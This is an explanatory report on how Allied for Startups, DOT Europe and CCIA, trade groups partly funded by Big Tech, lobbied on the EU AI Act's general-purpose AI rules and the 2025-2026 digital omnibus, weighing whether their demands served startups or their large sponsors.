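# Big Tech-funded startup and technology trade groups in EU AI Act lobbying

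## Who are Allied for Startups, DOT Europe and CCIA, and who pays for them?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates and campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Big Tech (Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft) has used associations it funds to push its own demands on EU artificial intelligence law, and has presented those demands as the needs of European startups and small firms. This criticism applies most directly to Allied for Startups, a network of national startup associations. The Observatory also counts DOT Europe and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) among Big Tech's lobby organisations.

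### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

The AI Act is an EU regulation that sorts AI systems by the risk their use carries. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and few for spam filters or video games. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), the Observatory's report on lobbying over the Act, gives an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of all AI would count as high-risk under the original proposal. Most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system professionally.

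Much of the lobbying concerned general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many ends and go into other firms' products, such as a large language model. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, left it out of the proposal because it meant to regulate only high-risk uses. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, brought it in. The main steps were these:

- April 2021: the Commission presents its proposal.
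- November 2021: the Council's first compromise text introduces general-purpose AI.
- December 2021: the European Parliament appoints Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache to steer the bill.
- June 2022: members of the Parliament file thousands of amendments.
- December 2022: the Council adopts its common position and puts off the detailed rules for general-purpose AI.
- June 2023: the Parliament adopts its own position.
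- December 2023: the two institutions reach a deal in trilogues, the closed three-way talks with the Commission that settle most EU laws.
- August 2024: the Act enters into force, with separate duties for general-purpose models. Its other duties start in stages over the following years.

In November 2025, before all of those stages had arrived, the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package that amends several EU laws on data, privacy and AI with the stated aim of simplifying them. Among other changes to the AI Act, it proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The AI part of the package is now law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026 and gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new start dates for those duties.

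### The Observatory

Corporate Europe Observatory is a research and campaign group that has operated since 1997. Its declared aim is to expose and challenge what it sees as corporations' disproportionate influence on EU policy, and to develop alternatives to corporate power. According to its *Who we are*, individual supporters, trusts and grant-making foundations fund it, and it refuses money from companies and EU institutions.

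The Observatory takes a side in this debate. It wants tighter digital rules and opposes the omnibus outright. Its evidence is often better than that might suggest, because much of it comes from official files. A reader can accept those files and still dispute the Observatory's interpretation of them. For the 2023 report, Schyns obtained Commission and Council documents through freedom of information requests, collected the records of lobby meetings that members of the Parliament had published, and interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts.

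LobbyFacts, a common source for lobbying budget figures, is a joint project of the Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims. The website republishes declarations from the EU's official register, where lobbyists report their own figures.

### Allied for Startups

Allied for Startups' *Shaping policy, empowering innovation* traces the group's origins to 2013 and to Melissa Blaustein, then working in Paris, who met four people there after they had all attended a startup policy event in London. They wanted governments to hear from startups. Their network grew from 14 members to more than 40, and Blaustein stepped down after ten years. The group joined the EU register in September 2015, and LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)* describes it as "the policy voice of startups in the EU and worldwide".

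According to Allied for Startups' *Encouraging Collaboration, Fueling Innovation*, full membership is for organisations that represent and support startups at national level. Individuals and smaller organisations can become "friends" of the network, which involves less commitment. Founders are therefore represented indirectly, when their companies join a national association that is a member of Allied for Startups.

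Some of those associations are substantial. Germany's Startup-Verband had 1,034 members in July 2024, and its August 2026 entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, lists Allied for Startups among its seven memberships. This bears on the charge that Allied for Startups is a front group, meaning a body that presents itself as speaking for one group while serving a funder whose role it hides or plays down. The crudest front groups have no real members, but Allied for Startups does have real startup associations behind it. It is harder to establish whether those associations or the sponsors decide what it says.

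Schyns reported in February 2023 that Allied for Startups' sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The group openly acknowledged having sponsors, but said that they have no voting rights and that "all our positions are formed in consultation with our startup association members".

The answer covers only formal decisions. An association can depend on a company that has no vote if the company's money pays the staff who draft its positions. How far that applied here depends on the five companies' share of its income, and Schyns's account of the sponsors gives no amounts. "Consultation" is also a vague term that could mean that member associations approve each text line by line, or that they receive a draft and a deadline.

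Schyns adds that observers find the group's positions close to Big Tech's, and notes that it signed a September 2022 letter against regulating general-purpose AI. Three members of the European Parliament had complained about the group and similar bodies during an earlier fight over platform rules.

The sponsor list is nearly four years old and may not match the 2026 sponsors. Allied for Startups' *The Power of our Community* divides the current network into members, friends, partners and affiliations. In 2026 Allied for Startups announced two partners from the startup world, the technology accelerator imec.istart in March and the venture investment platform SeedBlink in June. These announcements do not show whether the older sponsors remain.

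### DOT Europe and CCIA

DOT Europe and CCIA are trade associations that lobby openly for their member companies, and neither claims to be a startup group.

DOT Europe calls itself "the voice of the leading internet companies in Europe". It dates from 2000 and took its present name in 2020. An undated DOT Europe press notice lists 21 members: the five Big Tech companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft), plus Airbnb, Discord, Dropbox, eBay, Etsy, Expedia, Indeed, King, Mozilla, Nextdoor, OLX, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Yahoo and X. In June 2024 DOT Europe announced that the Chinese company Alibaba had joined.

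DOT Europe describes itself as consensus-based, with members agreeing on a collective stance. If it works that way in practice, neither Big Tech nor members such as Mozilla and Etsy can simply outvote the other. However, Schyns notes that Big Tech companies sit on the board. For 2023 the association declared lobbying costs of between €700,000 and €799,999 and the equivalent of four full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *DOT Europe*, which also counts 36 high-level meetings with the Commission. In the Parliament, Schyns found nine meetings on AI with MEPs by mid-January 2023, which put the association in the top ten but well behind Google's 28. The Parliament counts are incomplete because most MEPs did not have to report their meetings.

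CCIA is an American association founded in 1972, with an office in Brussels. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Officials can tell from its full name, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that its papers come from that industry.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), an analysis of the omnibus, calls CCIA and DOT Europe Big Tech lobby organisations, a blunt description but close to what their membership lists show. It does not name Allied for Startups. An official who hears from DOT Europe or CCIA can quickly find out who the members are. If either group misled anyone about small firms, it must have done so in particular arguments, by claiming that a rule would hurt startups when dropping it would mainly benefit a large member. Allied for Startups, by contrast, claims through its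 name to represent startups.

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited DOT Europe and CCIA to respond to that analysis and to a second Observatory report on social media. The Centre reports that DOT Europe did not reply (*Dot Europe did not respond*) and that CCIA declined to comment (*CCIA did not respond*). It asked Allied for Startups to respond only to the second report. In its reply, Allied for Startups (2026) rejected the claim that it had tried to block consumer protections in the planned Digital Fairness Act, and argued that startups "cannot absorb regulatory complexity in the same way as larger companies". The reply does not mention sponsors.

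### What the Transparency Register requires

Most of what outsiders know about these groups' budgets comes from the Transparency Register, the public database in which organisations that lobby the Commission, the Parliament and the Council declare their interests and budgets. An agreement between the three institutions, dated 20 May 2021, requires registrants to accept a code of conduct and declare their members, the organisations they belong to and any affiliated bodies.

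Under the agreement, a body that lobbies for commercial interests must estimate its yearly lobbying costs, in bands like the one DOT Europe declared. A registrant that does not represent commercial interests, such as a charity, must instead give its total budget and main sources of funding, and name any contributor that supplies more than a tenth of the budget, if the contribution is above €10,000. Allied for Startups declares lobbying costs, so it appears to fall under the commercial rule. If so, the register can show roughly how much it spends on lobbying without showing who supplied the money. Its entry could therefore leave out a sponsor that is neither a member nor an affiliate without breaking the rules.

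The Secretariat of the EU's Transparency Register checks entries only lightly. *The Transparency Register*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that the Secretariat had ten full-time staff in 2022 and carried out 4,238 targeted checks that year. By 2024 the register had more than 12,400 registrants. The Secretariat can ask a registrant for supporting documents and compare them with company databases and other public sources. Anyone can file a complaint. If the Secretariat finds the complaint admissible, it opens an investigation, asks the registrant to respond, and may suspend the entry in the meantime.

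One such complaint concerned Allied for Startups. On 10 October 2025 LobbyControl shared an announcement by the Observatory that the group had been "underreporting its lobby budget" for years, and that the register had made it correct its entry after the two organisations complained. The post calls Allied for Startups a "Big Tech front group". It gives no budget figures from before or after the correction, so the size of the error is unclear. An incorrect cost figure also does not by itself show who paid the costs. The February 2026 reply does not mention the budget.

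An older declaration, still in circulation, put the group's lobbying costs for 2020 at between €100,000 and €199,999 and its staff at the equivalent of three full-time lobbyists. Nothing connects it with the entry that the group had to correct, and it can't be used as a baseline for measuring the change. LobbyFacts warned at the time that the costs were "extraordinarily high" and that the group might have declared too much. Five years later, the two organisations that run LobbyFacts complained that the group had declared too little.

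Their complaints still have a decent record. The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending* describes 28 entries that the Observatory and LobbyControl had challenged as too high or too low. After the Secretariat investigated, 17 registrants updated their figures, 7 were removed from the register, and 4 confirmed that their information was correct. Nestlé was among the companies with faulty entries, so such errors aren't limited to front groups.

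The Secretariat can act on undisclosed funding as well as on wrong totals. It suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to Viktor Orbán, after the Observatory complained in 2025 that the think tank had not disclosed its budget and funding sources, according to The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*. MCC Brussels denies wrongdoing.

On 7 February 2024 the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU bodies, found "maladministration" in the Secretariat's handling of two complaints from July 2022. The published decision does not name the two registrants, but BEUC, which brought the complaints, identifies them as the No-Nutriscore Alliance and the consultancy Must & Partners, both active against a nutrition label for food. The case did not involve Allied for Startups, DOT Europe or CCIA.

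The case shows how little could satisfy the Secretariat. The alliance had declared no members or affiliates, but mentioned that other entities gave it "assistance". The same person had founded and managed both organisations. The Secretariat suspended the two entries, received explanations and some updates, and closed both investigations within the month. The Ombudsman told it to investigate more thoroughly, to check doubtful information against independent sources, and to clarify what counts as an "affiliate". The European Commission replied that the Secretariat already investigated thoroughly, but it accepted the point about affiliates and said the Secretariat had revised its guidelines and the registration form. The change on affiliates is the most relevant to a group with sponsors, because a company that funds an association without joining it will appear in the association's entry only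 if it counts as an affiliate.

### How much the sector spends

With those reservations about accuracy, the register gives a rough measure of the money around these groups. In *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, Stieffatre (2025) reports on a study by the Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that the digital industry's declared annual lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The 2025 total covers 733 registered groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025), ten of which account for €49 million, about a third. Meta alone declares €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. DOT Europe's declared costs for 2023 are less than a twelfth of Meta's. A company of Meta's size has plenty of its own lobbyists, but an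 association can add other companies' names to its position.

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a lower figure, €73 million, because it covers only the 23 biggest spenders in the technology sector, each of which declares at least €1 million a year. Spending in that top tier has risen by 57.8 per cent since 2020. The €151 million is not all Big Tech's money, since the ten largest spenders behind it include Qualcomm, Intel, Samsung and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica.

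## What did the groups ask for in the AI Act negotiations, and would startups have gained?

In 2022 EU lawmakers had to decide whether the AI Act's duties for high-risk products that use a general-purpose model should fall on the company that builds the model, on the firm that adapts it to the high-risk use, or partly on each. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft build these models, while many startups only adapt or use them. Allied for Startups nevertheless opposed duties on the builders, as did CCIA and DOT Europe.

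The dispute grew when the French government, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed requirements for general-purpose systems that were lighter than the high-risk rules. Companies would have checked their own compliance. Council minutes from May 2022, which Schyns obtained, show that some governments welcomed the idea and others wanted general-purpose AI left out.

Google told the Commission that the proposal "completely shifts the burden" to model builders. It argued that the firm adapting a model to a high-risk use should be responsible for compliance. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was next to chair the Council, arguing that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose.

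### An invented example: screening job applicants

Suppose a 20-person firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm builds the tool on a large company's language model. Its software sends requests to the model through a connection called an API, but the firm can't see how the large company made the model. The employers who use the tool are deployers.

Recruitment is a high-risk use. The small firm puts the tool on the market, so it is the tool's provider whichever side wins the dispute. The outcome affects only how much the large company has to do as well.

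| Task | Model left out of the Act | Duties shared with the builder | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document training data | Small firm, including for data it has never seen | Large company for the model, small firm for data it adds | Large company documents the model's data and describes it to the small firm, which answers for the data it adds |
| Test accuracy | Small firm | Large company tests the model, small firm tests the rankings | Small firm tests the tool, using the large company's account of the model's capabilities and limits |
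| Manage risk | Small firm | Each for its own part | Small firm for hiring risks; large company only for "systemic" risks, if its model is among the most powerful |

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, objected to the first of these arrangements. It reviewed the draft Act's articles in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* and concluded that small firms might find compliance impossible because they would have no access to the source data, could not write full technical documentation, and could not vouch for how the builder had managed risk and quality.

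The objection is most convincing on training data, because only the builder knows what went into the model. It is weaker on accuracy, because the firm in the example is better placed to run the tool on test applications and count the mistakes than a builder that has never heard of the tool. Microsoft's point about unknown purposes therefore has some force, but it only supports dividing the work between the firm and the builder.

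The Council's December 2022 text divided the compliance work between companies that build AI models and firms that use them, with a large exception. It exempted builders that stated in good faith that customers must not use the model for high-risk purposes. A large company could then have ruled out recruitment in its instructions, and a small firm that wanted to use the model for recruitment would have had to find another one or do all the compliance work itself.

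The final Act keeps a narrower version of that exception. Under Article 25, a firm that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system. The original provider must cooperate and supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. Article 53 also requires builders of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them, although most open-source models are exempt. A small firm therefore gets some of what it needs, but it must still meet the high-risk requirements.

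### The BSA letter and the February 2023 study

In September 2022, BSA, a software association that Microsoft created in 1988, organised a joint statement against the proposals. Allied for Startups signed the statement, which BSA (2022) presented as the work of ten associations. The signatories urged the EU institutions to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. BSA argued that such systems serve mainly low-risk uses and that the proposed duties would discourage developers "large and small" from building them.

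Sebastiano Toffaletti, the secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech had asked some firms in his network to sign too. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms or startups. Leaving the models out of the Act would have shifted compliance work onto these smaller companies.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that the Act did not fit small firms. In October 2022 it presented its proposed changes in the *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, signed by 60 companies and business associations. The signatories asked for lower fines for smaller developers, more guidance, test environments designed for small firms, and a better balance of duties between large developers and the smaller firms that depend on them. So two organisations that both claimed to speak for small technology firms had taken opposite sides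 on general-purpose AI within about a month.

Schyns's February 2023 study has stronger evidence about Google and Microsoft than about Allied for Startups. The official documents show clearly what the two companies wanted. The case against Allied for Startups depends on its signature, its sponsors, Toffaletti's account and the opinion of unnamed observers. None of the documents Schyns quotes shows a sponsor telling the group what to say.

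The study also gives a sense of how many lobbyists were competing for attention. By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists. The most frequent visitors were:

| Organisation | Recorded meetings |
|---|---:|
| Google | 28 |
| BEUC, the European consumer organisation | 18 |
| Microsoft | 14 |
| Siemens | 12 |
| European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network | 11 |
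| Meta | 10 |
| Bosch, Huawei, AlgorithmWatch and DOT Europe | 9 each |

Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the meetings. However, most MEPs did not have to report meetings, and some of those required to do so complied only after Schyns contacted them. Meetings with assistants, who often draft the amendments, did not count. The search also picked up meetings on AI in general, so the total is not limited to meetings on the Act. The total also does not measure how much any meeting changed the text.

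According to Corporate Europe Observatory, corporate interests were involved in 66 per cent of MEPs' meetings on the Act in 2023 and 86 per cent of those held by senior Commission officials. In a later article on the final deal, it put the Commission figure at 78 per cent.

Schyns expected lawmakers to put off strict duties for general-purpose AI, and counted that as a victory for Big Tech. The Council did put them off, but the Parliament adopted detailed duties in June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Big Tech's lobbying may have weakened those duties, but the final law still included a reduced set.

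### Were many startups in scope?

Allied for Startups told Schyns that "many European startups are in the scope, too". The same words appear in the *AI Act Impact Survey*, which the German organisation appliedAI published in December 2022 with AI associations and startup centres from several countries. Of the 113 participating startups, 45 per cent considered their system general-purpose.

The questionnaire defined general-purpose AI broadly, as any system able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or pattern detection. A company could answer yes if it had trained a large language model, sold a small speech recogniser, or built a translation service on somebody else's model. The survey had no question about who had trained the underlying model. The 45 per cent therefore does not measure how many startups build the kind of model that Google and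 Microsoft were defending.

The reply still had a basis in the draft law. The Council's definition was about as broad as the survey's, so some small companies would have faced duties designed for much larger ones. CCIA similarly complained that the definition could cover simple models that recognise straight lines. But a narrower definition, or an exemption for small builders, would have solved that problem while keeping the duties on the largest companies. The final Act applies its model duties only to models of "significant generality", and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rough minimum of computing power.

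Between 33 and 50 per cent of the surveyed startups' systems could count as high-risk, and about half of the startups that estimated their compliance costs put them between €160,000 and €330,000. Any of these firms that relied on another company's model stood to gain from better documentation, which put them on the other side of the dispute. In the survey, appliedAI's Till Klein called regulating general-purpose AI "a reasonable idea", since most large models came from outside the EU, but he criticised how lawmakers were doing it. Allied for Startups' short summary, *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey*, repeats the 45 per cent figure but leaves out Klein's remark.

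The survey can't explain the group's signature on the BSA letter either, because startups answered it in October and November 2022, after the group had signed. Allied for Startups explained its reasoning more fully on 2 December in *AI Act & startups* (2022). The paper described startups as builders, adapters and users of general-purpose AI, and argued that high costs for builders would keep new ones out of the market, leaving startups that only use models with fewer suppliers to choose from.

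That is a serious argument, and it gives a firm like the one in the example a reason to care about costs it does not pay itself. Whether the firm would have gained overall without the duties depends on how many new suppliers they would have kept out, which Allied for Startups did not estimate. The firm would certainly have lost information that only the builder could provide.

Allied for Startups also worried that builders might stop startups from changing their models for fear of high-risk uses. CCIA wanted to keep the Council's exception, which encouraged such restrictions by letting a builder avoid its duties if it forbade high-risk uses.

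### What CCIA and DOT Europe asked for

CCIA set out its position in July 2023, before the main negotiations between the Parliament and the Council. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) contains twelve recommendations. On general-purpose AI, the association wanted:

- duties only where somebody puts a model to a high-risk use
- an exemption for builders that prohibit high-risk uses or keep a model for their own services
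- documentation, technical access and other help for firms that build on a model, but no formal conformity assessment of the model itself
- no public summary of the copyrighted material used in training
- no duties for models already on the market, unless somebody substantially changes them

The third request would have helped the firm in the example, and the final Act includes a similar provision. The other requests mainly favoured companies that build AI models, and the last would have most helped those already selling them.

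In September 2023, CCIA led a coalition of 15 associations in repeating the central demand. CCIA Europe's *Regulate High-Risk Use Instead of Technology, EU Negotiators Told By Industry* (2023) says the associations represented developers, deployers and users of AI.

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. CCIA, DOT Europe and Allied for Startups each published a letter on 23 October. The shared date is weak evidence that they coordinated, because a round of talks was about to begin.

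CCIA Europe (2023) opposed "asymmetric" duties aimed at a few providers, and argued that smaller companies' models could have as much impact as larger companies' models. That is an argument against treating small developers more gently, which is close to the opposite of pleading for startups. DOT Europe (2023) also rejected tiers. It asked that the Act not duplicate existing rules on the recommendation systems of very large platforms, a concern for several of its members but hardly for a new company. Neither group presented its demands as the needs of startups in these letters.

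In its 2023 letter, *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups*, Allied for Startups opposed covering general-purpose AI and foundation models (large models that serve as the base for other products) at all. It cited the 45 per cent figure and warned of barriers to entry. Tiered rules would have spared most small builders the heaviest duties, but the group neither supported tiers nor asked for a specific exemption. It made only a general request that any rules take account of startups' finances and technical means.

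The survey gives a reason to distrust exemptions: startups that want to grow may have to plan for the full rules from the beginning to avoid redoing work later. This argument applies to a limit based on staff or turnover, but it is less persuasive for a tier that only the world's most powerful models would reach. The group's position on that tier served its largest sponsors better than it served most startups.

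CCIA and DOT Europe shifted their position slightly in November. With BSA and three other associations, they still objected to the proposed duties on models but called for a formal mechanism for builders and deployers to share information. Allied for Startups is not among the six signatories listed in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023).

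### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Some European startups did build large models, and two of them had considerable influence on the outcome. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023, had 22 employees. Its adviser and main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The German company Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobby papers, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models.

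France, Germany and Italy then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Legal scholars writing for Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the proposal to pressure from the two companies. The final deal, reached in December 2023 after a 36-hour negotiation, dropped most of the duties the Parliament had wanted. It kept mainly transparency duties, with stricter rules for models above a threshold of computing power. By the Observatory's account, only GPT-4 then met that threshold. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

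Mistral and Aleph Alpha had their own reason to object to the rules, since they would have had to comply too, with far fewer staff than Google. This complicates the charge that Big Tech was using startups as cover.

Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless treats them as allies of Big Tech. In February 2024, two months after the AI Act deal, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and distribute its models. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been planning this during the negotiations. He reported that many participants had seen Big Tech's lobbying fade towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work". Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

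The question was reasonable given the timing, but the Observatory produced no document showing that Microsoft had directed Mistral's lobbying or promised the investment in return. A company can share an interest with a larger rival and later need that rival's computers without any such deal. Euronews (2025) reports that SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, found that 10 of the 12 AI firms it studied relied on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

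Mistral and Aleph Alpha are evidence for Allied for Startups' claim that European startups were among the companies building models, but they don't show that there were many. Their interests also differed from those of a firm that only adapts a model, which would still have wanted Mistral to document its training data.

### The statements on the code of practice

After the Act entered into force, the debate moved to a voluntary code of practice on how builders of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Allied for Startups lists three joint statements on the code between October 2024 and May 2025.

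The first, Allied for Startups' *Industry Statement on the Risks of GPAI Regulation for Startups*, is dated 24 October 2024 but reproduces the letter of October 2023 word for word. It still refers to what people want in "the final version of the AI Act", although the Act had by then been law for nearly three months. It names no signatory other than Allied for Startups and its members.

Allied for Startups announced the statement of 3 April 2025 with "12 leading industry organisations", but the *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* lists 14 signatories besides Allied for Startups. Two of them, Danish Entrepreneurs and Startup Hungary, are startup or entrepreneur groups, judging by their names. Most of the others are national technology or industry associations, such as Germany's Bitkom, Technology Ireland and the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic.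 Neither CCIA nor DOT Europe signed. The signatories wanted fewer burdens, simpler duties and legal clarity for companies that modify and deploy models.

The groups asked for clarity for companies that modify models. This would clearly have helped startups, which might otherwise be legally treated as "builders" for adjusting someone else's model. The groups also asked for lighter duties, which mattered chiefly to the companies that the code covers. A startup that only uses a model doesn't sign the code, and it may learn less about the model if the builder has to test and disclose less.

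On 26 May Allied for Startups published another statement, *Industry Joint Statement Calling For Simplification of the EU GPAI Code*, without naming the other signatories. The signatories asked for a simpler code and practical guidance for startups, and complained that the draft went "beyond the scope of the AI Act". Microsoft and Google had used the same phrase in confidential papers to governments, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Meta had made the same complaint publicly. Lobbyists often use this phrase, so it is weak evidence of coordination. The investigation found a closer match between Google and Microsoft, which had used identical wording to argue that model developers should not have to check for large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made that check optional in most cases, which matters to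 anyone who builds a hiring tool on one of their models.

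## What did the groups seek in the digital omnibus, and does agreement with Big Tech prove control?

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's digital omnibus with papers from technology companies and their associations, and concluded that the proposals closely mirrored Big Tech's positions. They quoted CCIA and DOT Europe but not Allied for Startups, so evidence of that group's demands has to come from its own papers.

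### How the January 2026 analysis worked

For each change, the two organisations printed the Commission's proposed wording and quoted lobby papers that had asked for something similar. Many of the quotations come from responses to a public Commission consultation, and others from letters to national governments.

Five of the eight changes concerned data protection, such as letting companies train AI on personal data without first asking for consent. The other three concerned the AI Act: a later start for high-risk duties, an end to registration for some systems, and wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of the eight as close to Big Tech's positions. The exception is the change on automated decision-making, where the Observatory and LobbyControl think insurers had more influence.

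Some of the matches are loose. The Commission proposed that companies could refuse a request for personal data if the person was abusing the right of access. The analysis traces this proposal to Google, which had asked the German government in August 2025 for an exemption where answering would take "disproportionate effort". Both changes would help a company turn down requests, but on different grounds.

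The method also works backward from changes the Commission made to companies that wanted them, so it omits failed demands and can't show how often Big Tech gets its way. Several of CCIA's demands failed. On the day of the proposal, CCIA Europe (2025) complained that its concerns about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on online platforms, remained unresolved.

### The delay of the high-risk duties

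Many high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. In its October 2025 consultation response, CCIA Europe (2025) asked to delay the duties until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or standards became available. DigitalEurope, whose members include all the Big Tech companies, made nearly the same request, while Meta wanted to pause the whole Act.

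The Commission instead proposed that duties for uses such as recruitment would start six months after it decided that the necessary support was ready, and duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, 12 months after. If it made no such decision, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

A company selling a recruitment tool could therefore have had only six months' notice, half of what CCIA Europe wanted. The association's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called that too short and asked lawmakers to drop the trigger and keep the two final dates.

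The Parliament and the Council both moved to fixed deadlines, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the same two dates for both institutions, and the final law contains them.

CCIA got the definitive deadlines it asked for in January, but others also supported them. Denmark did so in comments to the Council of the EU. KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association, did so in its *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), although it also wanted the dates to move automatically if standards were still missing.

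The delay gives the 20-person recruitment firm in the earlier example up to 16 more months to prepare. Leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act would have moved work from large companies to small ones, but the delay does not. It mainly disadvantages job applicants and other people whom the duties protect. It also disadvantages companies that prepared for the original date, as BEUC argues in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

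### The end of registration for some systems

Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system in a normally high-risk area, such as recruitment, can decide that the system is an exception because it poses no significant risk. Article 49(2) still requires the provider to register it in a public EU database.

Suppose a firm sells software that converts job applications into a common format before a recruiter reads them. The firm may reasonably conclude that the software is not high-risk. The original Act requires it to record that conclusion in the database, but under the Commission's proposal it would only have to keep its assessment on file and show it to the authorities on request.

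DOT Europe asked for this change directly, saying that a provider that gave concrete reasons for the exception should not have to register. DigitalEurope went further and wanted to abolish mandatory registration. CCIA focused on widening the exception so that Article 6(3) would cover any system without a significant risk of harm, and gave emotion recognition for market research as an example.

The Observatory and LobbyControl wrote that the change would remove "any possibility of public oversight". That is an exaggeration, because authorities could still demand the assessment and challenge it. KI Bundesverband argues that registration adds nothing because of this power. But an authority can't ask for an assessment of a system it doesn't know exists, and a rejected applicant or a journalist would have no assessment to look at. The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change,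 citing accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

The later dates for high-risk duties are a confirmed success for the associations. The positions published before the final negotiations do not show whether the proposal to end registration also survived. KI Bundesverband noted in March 2026 that the Parliament's legal affairs committee opposed it.

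The data-protection proposals are in a separate bill, so they did not become law with the AI amendments. In *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU objected to the Parliament's choice of lead negotiator for that bill. It said the MEP had worked at Meta and had not declared this as a potential conflict of interest. It is unclear how far the bill has moved since.

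### What Allied for Startups asked for

Allied for Startups responded to the same consultation as CCIA. Its *A simplified digital single market for innovation and growth* (2025), dated 14 October, warned that the August 2026 start left startups little time to prepare. It asked for consistent guidance and practical compliance tools, but not for a 12-month delay or a pause of the Act. When the Commission proposed the delay in November, Allied for Startups welcomed it.

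Allied for Startups published a fuller position, *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals*, on 17 March 2026. The table compares the group's demands in these papers with CCIA's.

| Issue | Allied for Startups | CCIA Europe |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Clear, fixed timelines | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Registration | Not mentioned in its published summary | A wider exception from high-risk status |
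| Sensitive data for detecting bias | A clear legal basis | A legal basis covering all AI systems and models |
| Smaller companies | Explicit recognition of startups and scale-ups | The same relief for companies of every size |
| Cookies | More legal grounds than consent; no control by browsers | More legal grounds than consent; no control by browsers |
| Cloud services | Easier movement of data, but protection for long contracts | No mandatory interoperability standards for now |
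| New digital laws | A pause until existing laws are in place | Postponement where new proposals overlap with existing laws |

The January analysis quotes DOT Europe on only two of these issues. DOT Europe made a request about registration that Allied for Startups did not mention, but the two groups were closer on sensitive data. DOT Europe told the Danish government that strict limits on such data made it harder to develop accurate and fair AI, particularly in healthcare.

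The groups disagree most sharply over smaller companies. The Commission had proposed simpler documentation, simpler quality management and adapted penalties for SMEs and for companies slightly above that size. CCIA wanted these for every company, arguing that a system's risk depends on its use and not on its maker's size. That argument is fair about risk but less persuasive about cost, since a large company can spread compliance costs over far more sales. Allied for Startups, by contrast, wanted different treatment for fast-growing companies, with rules that account for how little staff and money they have for compliance.

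The two come closest on cookies and new laws. Both associations wanted companies to have alternatives to asking for cookie consent and objected to browsers making the choice for users. Startups that depend on advertising would benefit, and so would Google and Meta. A pause on new digital laws would spare startups some legal work, but it would also protect large platforms from rules aimed mainly at them.

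### Did CCIA and DOT Europe speak for small firms?

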